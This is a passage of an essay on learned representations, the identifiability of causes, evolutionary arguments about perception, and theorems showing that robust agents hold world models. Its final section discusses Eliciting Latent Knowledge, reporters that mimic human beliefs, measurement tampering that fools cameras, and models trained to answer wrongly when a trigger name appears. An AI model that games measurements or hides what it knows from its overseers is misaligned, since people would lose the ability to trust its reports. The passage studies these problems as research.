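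Nelson and colleagues proved that representations can be stable across training runs with few assumptions about the world. If two autoencoders produce the same outputs and their decoders preserve distances exactly, the distance between any two codes equals the distance between the corresponding outputs, which is the same in both runs. The two sets of codes therefore differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. If the decoders distort distances a little, this still holds approximately. Independent component analysis (ICA) can then remove much of the remaining rotation without information about the causes.

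Proving that the codes match the true causes also requires that the process turning causes into inputs nearly preserve distances, that the causes be independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder reconstruct its input perfectly. Sliding a white square across a black background meets the distance condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. A cup moving towards a camera doesn't meet it exactly, because each step changes more pixels as the cup fills more of the picture. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that these distance conditions are hard to test.

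They had more direct evidence from four sets of images with known causes. An ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.39 on a measure of how well each variable depended on only one cause, and 0.65 after ICA. A β-VAE, trained with a penalty meant to separate causes, scored 0.59. They used the known causes to choose the best settings for each method, which someone with unlabelled data couldn't do.

Nelson and colleagues then turned to microscope images of cells, where nobody has a full list of causes. Biologists edit a gene and look for changes in the cells, but images also differ between microscopes, laboratories and experiments, and these technical differences are called batch effects. They trained a classifier on the codes of a large masked autoencoder to distinguish edited cells from unedited ones, and tested it on plates of cells not used in training. They also tried whitening the codes, which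 makes the variables uncorrelated with equal variance, and then rotating them by ICA or at random. The table shows the results for three of the six genes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Edited gene | Original codes | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
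| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

ICA improved on whitening for all six genes, though only by 0.004 to 0.025. The classifier used decision trees, which split on one variable at a time, so it should do better when a few variables carry most of the biological effect. ICA did concentrate the effect. The most useful quarter of the variables predicted the edits 16% better than the rest with the original codes, and 39% better after ICA.

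Better results on new plates suggest that ICA helped to separate biology from batch effects, because a classifier that relied on quirks of its training plates would do worse on others. The results do not show that each variable corresponds to one biological factor. The microscope is as much a cause of these images as the gene is. Biologists want to ignore the microscope's influence, but an engineer looking for a faulty lens would need the variables they discard.

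## Whether acting well requires the true causes

The biologist and the engineer would keep different variables from the same microscope images because they have different jobs. This suggests a third standard, usefulness, by which a representation succeeds if the agent using it acts well.

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) works through a very small case completely. Its world has four equally likely states, each named by two binary digits. These states match the photographs of the cup and the lamp if the left digit gives the cup's side and the right digit gives the lamp's. Suppose the task is to say where the cup is. A representation that distinguishes only the cup's two positions holds 1 bit about the world, and an agent using it is always right. Another representation merges the two pictures with the lamp on the left and keeps the other two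 separate. It holds 1.5 bits on average, but an agent using it is right only 75% of the time, because it has to guess whenever the lamp is on the left.

Keeping less information is no advantage in itself, because adding distinctions to a representation can't lower its best score unless there is a penalty for keeping them. When the task changes to locating the lamp, the 1-bit representation does no better than a coin toss. Only a representation that distinguishes all four states allows perfect answers about the cup, the lamp and whether the two match.

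A network with a match variable and a lamp variable distinguishes all four. Many tasks can therefore force a representation to hold information about the causes without giving each cause its own variable.

### Fitness and truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues argue that evolution shaped perception to guide behaviour and hide the world as it really is. They compare perceptions to the icons on a computer desktop, which help people use files without showing how the machine stores them. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch best in water of medium salinity. On a scale from 0 to 100 with the ideal at 50, pools at 30 and 70 are equally good. If the frog can have only four percepts, it does better to perceive how good a pool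 is than how salty it is, because it gains nothing by telling those two pools apart. In Hoffman and colleagues' simulations of evolution, perceptual systems of this kind drove out those that tracked the quantity itself.

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues offer a proof in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, using a game in which two animals take turns choosing territories that hold different amounts of a resource, such as water. The animals perceive each territory only as a sensory state, such as red or blue, and several amounts can produce the same state.

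An animal with the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable amount behind each sensory state, then chooses the state whose most probable amount has the highest payoff. For each state, an animal with the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over every amount that could have produced it, weighted by probability, then chooses the state with the highest average. Suppose the payoff is 10 for an amount of 50 and falls by 1 for every 5 units above or below that.

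| Sensory state | Possible amounts | Payoff of the most probable amount | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 (40%), 0 (30%), 100 (30%) | 10 | 4 |
| Blue | 30 (40%), 40 (30%), 60 (30%) | 6 | 7.2 |

The Truth animal chooses red and earns 4 on average, while the Fitness-only animal chooses blue and earns 7.2. Prakash and colleagues conclude that natural selection does not favour accurate perception, and that the pressure against it grows as the world or the perceptual system becomes more complex.

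The conclusion goes further than the game supports. Both animals have the same sensory states, face the same payoffs and know the same probabilities, so the game compares two ways of choosing, not two ways of perceiving. The winning, fitness-first animal also uses more knowledge of the world than the Truth animal. It considers every amount that could lie behind red, while the Truth animal acts as if its best guess were certain. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) therefore raises the question of whether the fitness-first animal needs truth too.

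Evolution could give the animal a liking for blue that requires no calculation. This would work as long as the payoffs and probabilities stayed the same. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects that the theorem gives no guidance on how to find the features that matter for fitness. It also calls the basic result circular, because evolution favours whatever improves fitness.

### When the goals change

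The frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. For feeding, the pool at 30 is better than the pool at 70, but a frog that perceives only how good pools are for eggs can't tell them apart. It could if its perception changed to suit each goal, but Berke and colleagues argue that perception is too inflexible for this. A stick doesn't look different when someone wants a weapon instead of firewood, so one set of percepts has to serve every goal. In their simulations, the difference between systems tuned to payoffs and systems that track the world disappeared as the number of independent payoffs grew.

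Berke and colleagues point out that the payoff that matters to an animal depends on what it is doing at the moment. A defender of Hoffman could answer that evolution would tune perception to the average of all the payoffs, but then a pool that is excellent for eggs and useless for food would look the same as one that is mediocre for both.

This is a good reply to the evolutionary argument, but it doesn't fully justify the source-tracking standard. However many goals an animal has, it won't represent a feature of the world that affects none of its payoffs. The reply also gives no reason to prefer one set of variables over another that holds the same information. An animal that often needs to know whether the lamp is on the cup's side might be better off with the match variable than with one for the cup.

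### Enough for one estimate

A statistician who wants to know the size of a single effect faces a narrower version of the question. Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, studied records of disaster losses, which some American counties report less accurately than others. Their model is

reported loss = true loss + αA

where A is 1 if a county's reporting is biased and 0 if it isn't, and α is the size of the bias. To estimate α, they compare biased counties with unbiased ones that suffered similar damage. They judge similarity by latent variables learned from satellite measurements, such as how much built-up land turned to water.

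These latent variables don't have to correspond to separate causes. Suppose the true causes are flood depth and wind speed, and each of two latent variables holds a different mixture of them. Two counties have the same pair of mixtures exactly when they have the same depth and wind speed, so matching counties on the mixtures gives the same α as matching them on the causes. Vishnubhatla and colleagues therefore say that recovering the true causal variables is sufficient for their purpose but not necessary.

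The paper's claim that its matching method also works after any affine change to the latent variables is too strong. The method matches each county with its nearest neighbours, and stretching one variable can change which neighbours are nearest, though a rotation would not.

The variable for A has to meet a stricter requirement, because if it also contained some flood depth, the comparison would partly measure the flood. A causal estimate can thus require a separate variable for one cause while leaving the others mixed together. In tests with 10,000 synthetic records and a true bias of 5, the average estimates ranged from 3.9 to 4.8, fairly close but always too low.

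### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, argue in the opposite direction, from good decisions to knowledge of causes. They consider an agent that makes one decision, such as whether to carry an umbrella, after learning how someone has altered the world. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine the payoff. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.
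- The best decision depends on how probable the different states of the world are.
- The agent makes the best decision after every local intervention, which changes a variable without reference to any other, and after every random mixture of such interventions.

For almost all environments of this kind, the agent's decisions reveal which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. This holds for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the payoff, including those the agent never observes.

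The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above one half, and the chance in the unaltered world is p. An experimenter announces that a machine will force it to rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now

q + (1 − q)p

If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when q reaches 0.375, then p must be (0.5 − 0.375) ÷ (1 − 0.375), or 0.2. Repeating the test after forcing the air pressure down gives the chance of rain at low pressure, and the experimenter can then test the causes of air pressure in the same way. Forcing down only the needle of a barometer should not change the value of q at which the agent switches. An agent that mistook the barometer for a cause of rain would switch at the wrong value.

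If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered probabilities have errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

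The result is strong because it assumes a very robust agent, one that can cope with changes to every relevant variable when the experimenter announces each change. The blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents must discover changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting to an unannounced change is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must know at least as much. The reply is correct, but it also means fewer real agents will satisfy the assumption.

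### Many goals in one world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the world the same and vary the agent's goals. The world has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, and for each goal it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an experimenter can extract an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices with

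|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose that a robot's push moves a cup with probability 0.7. An experimenter asks the robot to commit to moving the cup either at most k times or more than k times in its next 100 pushes. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70, so the experimenter can infer the probability from the value of k at which it switches.

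If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.03 for n = 501. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate models. An agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about P can be inferred from its choices.

Few agents are good at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an agent is not optimal and decides from its current state alone, its failure rate can't be capped below 100% across goals of all lengths. They note that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of parts of the world that don't matter to their task. But in an experiment by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and 5 actions, the extracted models were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. In *What Capable Agents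 Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance.

The larger difficulty for our question is that the 2025 theorem involves no hidden causes, because the agent sees the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, or even nothing informative at all. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals still concern the true state. An agent has to know the relevant probability to choose between them, although it can then move at random and may never find out whether it succeeded. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

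Nayebi's results for agents with partial observations fit this explanation. Different hidden worlds can lead to the same observable behaviour, so good performance doesn't show which of them is real. But an agent that performs well must have a memory that separates past experiences when they call for sufficiently different predictions. What the agent has to represent therefore depends on what its goals are about. For example, a robot has to represent the cup if it is graded on where the cup is, but only images if it is graded on what its camera will show.

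### What choices don't reveal

The extraction methods use only the agent's choices. If two robots always make the same choices, the methods extract the same model from both, even if one has a variable for the cup and the other has variables for the match and the lamp.

The experimenter also supplies the variables that the questions are about. The blog post on the 2024 theorem points out that the same procedure could extract a model of salt and blood pressure from a person, or one of diet and life expectancy, depending on the questions. It compares this with deducing a utility function from someone's consistent bets, which doesn't show that the person has such a function in their head. It concludes that the theorem is about behaviour, not internal structure. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit for the 2025 theorem, which proves that the agent's policy encodes a model but not that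 the agent uses it to plan.

Nayebi comes closer to describing the agent's internals. Two agents that perform almost perfectly and keep no unnecessary distinctions must distinguish the same situations, up to an invertible recoding. A recoding of this kind turns a variable for the cup into the match variable.

So these theorems support the source-tracking standard on what information an agent needs, but not on how the agent should arrange it. An agent that uses all its variables together can act well even if each one is a mixture of causes. The arrangement matters more to people working with the agent, such as an engineer who wants the household robot to move the cup without touching the knife.

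### The diamond in the vault

Someone may also want to read a representation without changing it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined how to do this in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. A network called the predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The owner wants a plan that keeps the diamond safe, so they look for one whose predicted video shows the diamond in its place.

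Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video looks the same as it would if the diamond were safe. The predictor can get every pixel right in both cases, so the owner can't use its accuracy to determine whether the diamond is safe.

The predictor's internal activity may still contain the answer. To predict what the camera would show if the photograph fell over, for example, the predictor would have to distinguish a real diamond from a picture of one. The owner could therefore train another network, the reporter, to read that activity and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" But people have to supply the training answers, and they can do so reliably only for cases they understand.

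The report describes two kinds of reporter that would do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal activity implies about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. If people are right about all 10,000 training cases, both reporters score 100%. Their answers differ on the thief's plan, but nobody has a correct answer for that case to train them on.

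Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider many ways to favour the translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow, and for each they look for a possible situation in which it would fail. A penalty on complexity, for example, could fail if the predictor represents the vault in terms unlike any human concept, because translating its state could then be more complicated than imitating a person. They leave open how to train a reporter that can be trusted even in the worst case.

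A predictor with a separate variable for each cause would make the reporter's job easier, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose one variable tracks the diamond and another tracks the diamond's image on the camera. Identifiability theorems don't determine the order of the variables. That seemed harmless earlier, but here the owner has to know which variable is which, and the two agree in every training case. To tell the variables apart, the owner needs at least one case where they differ and someone knows the truth.

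Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting world models could help people supervise agents that know more than they do. Their guarantee requires an agent competent at goals about the real state of the world. If the agent treats "keep the diamond in the vault" as "keep a diamond on the screen", the extracted probabilities will describe the screen. The diamond's owner could detect this only by checking the agent's success in cases where the screen is misleading. The certification procedure that Lu and colleagues propose has a similar limitation, since it takes the true probability of a transition as an input.

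Experiments have had partial success. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built text versions of the problem, in which every measurement can indicate success even though the desired outcome never happened. Their detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the data sets, but left room for improvement. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the text. Linear probes of the models' middle layers usually still recovered the right answer, even for questions harder than those used to train the probes. But people already knew the right answers to these questions, and the models had learned to give them when Bob was absent. Recovering the truth would be much harder with a predictor that represents the vault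 in terms no person uses.
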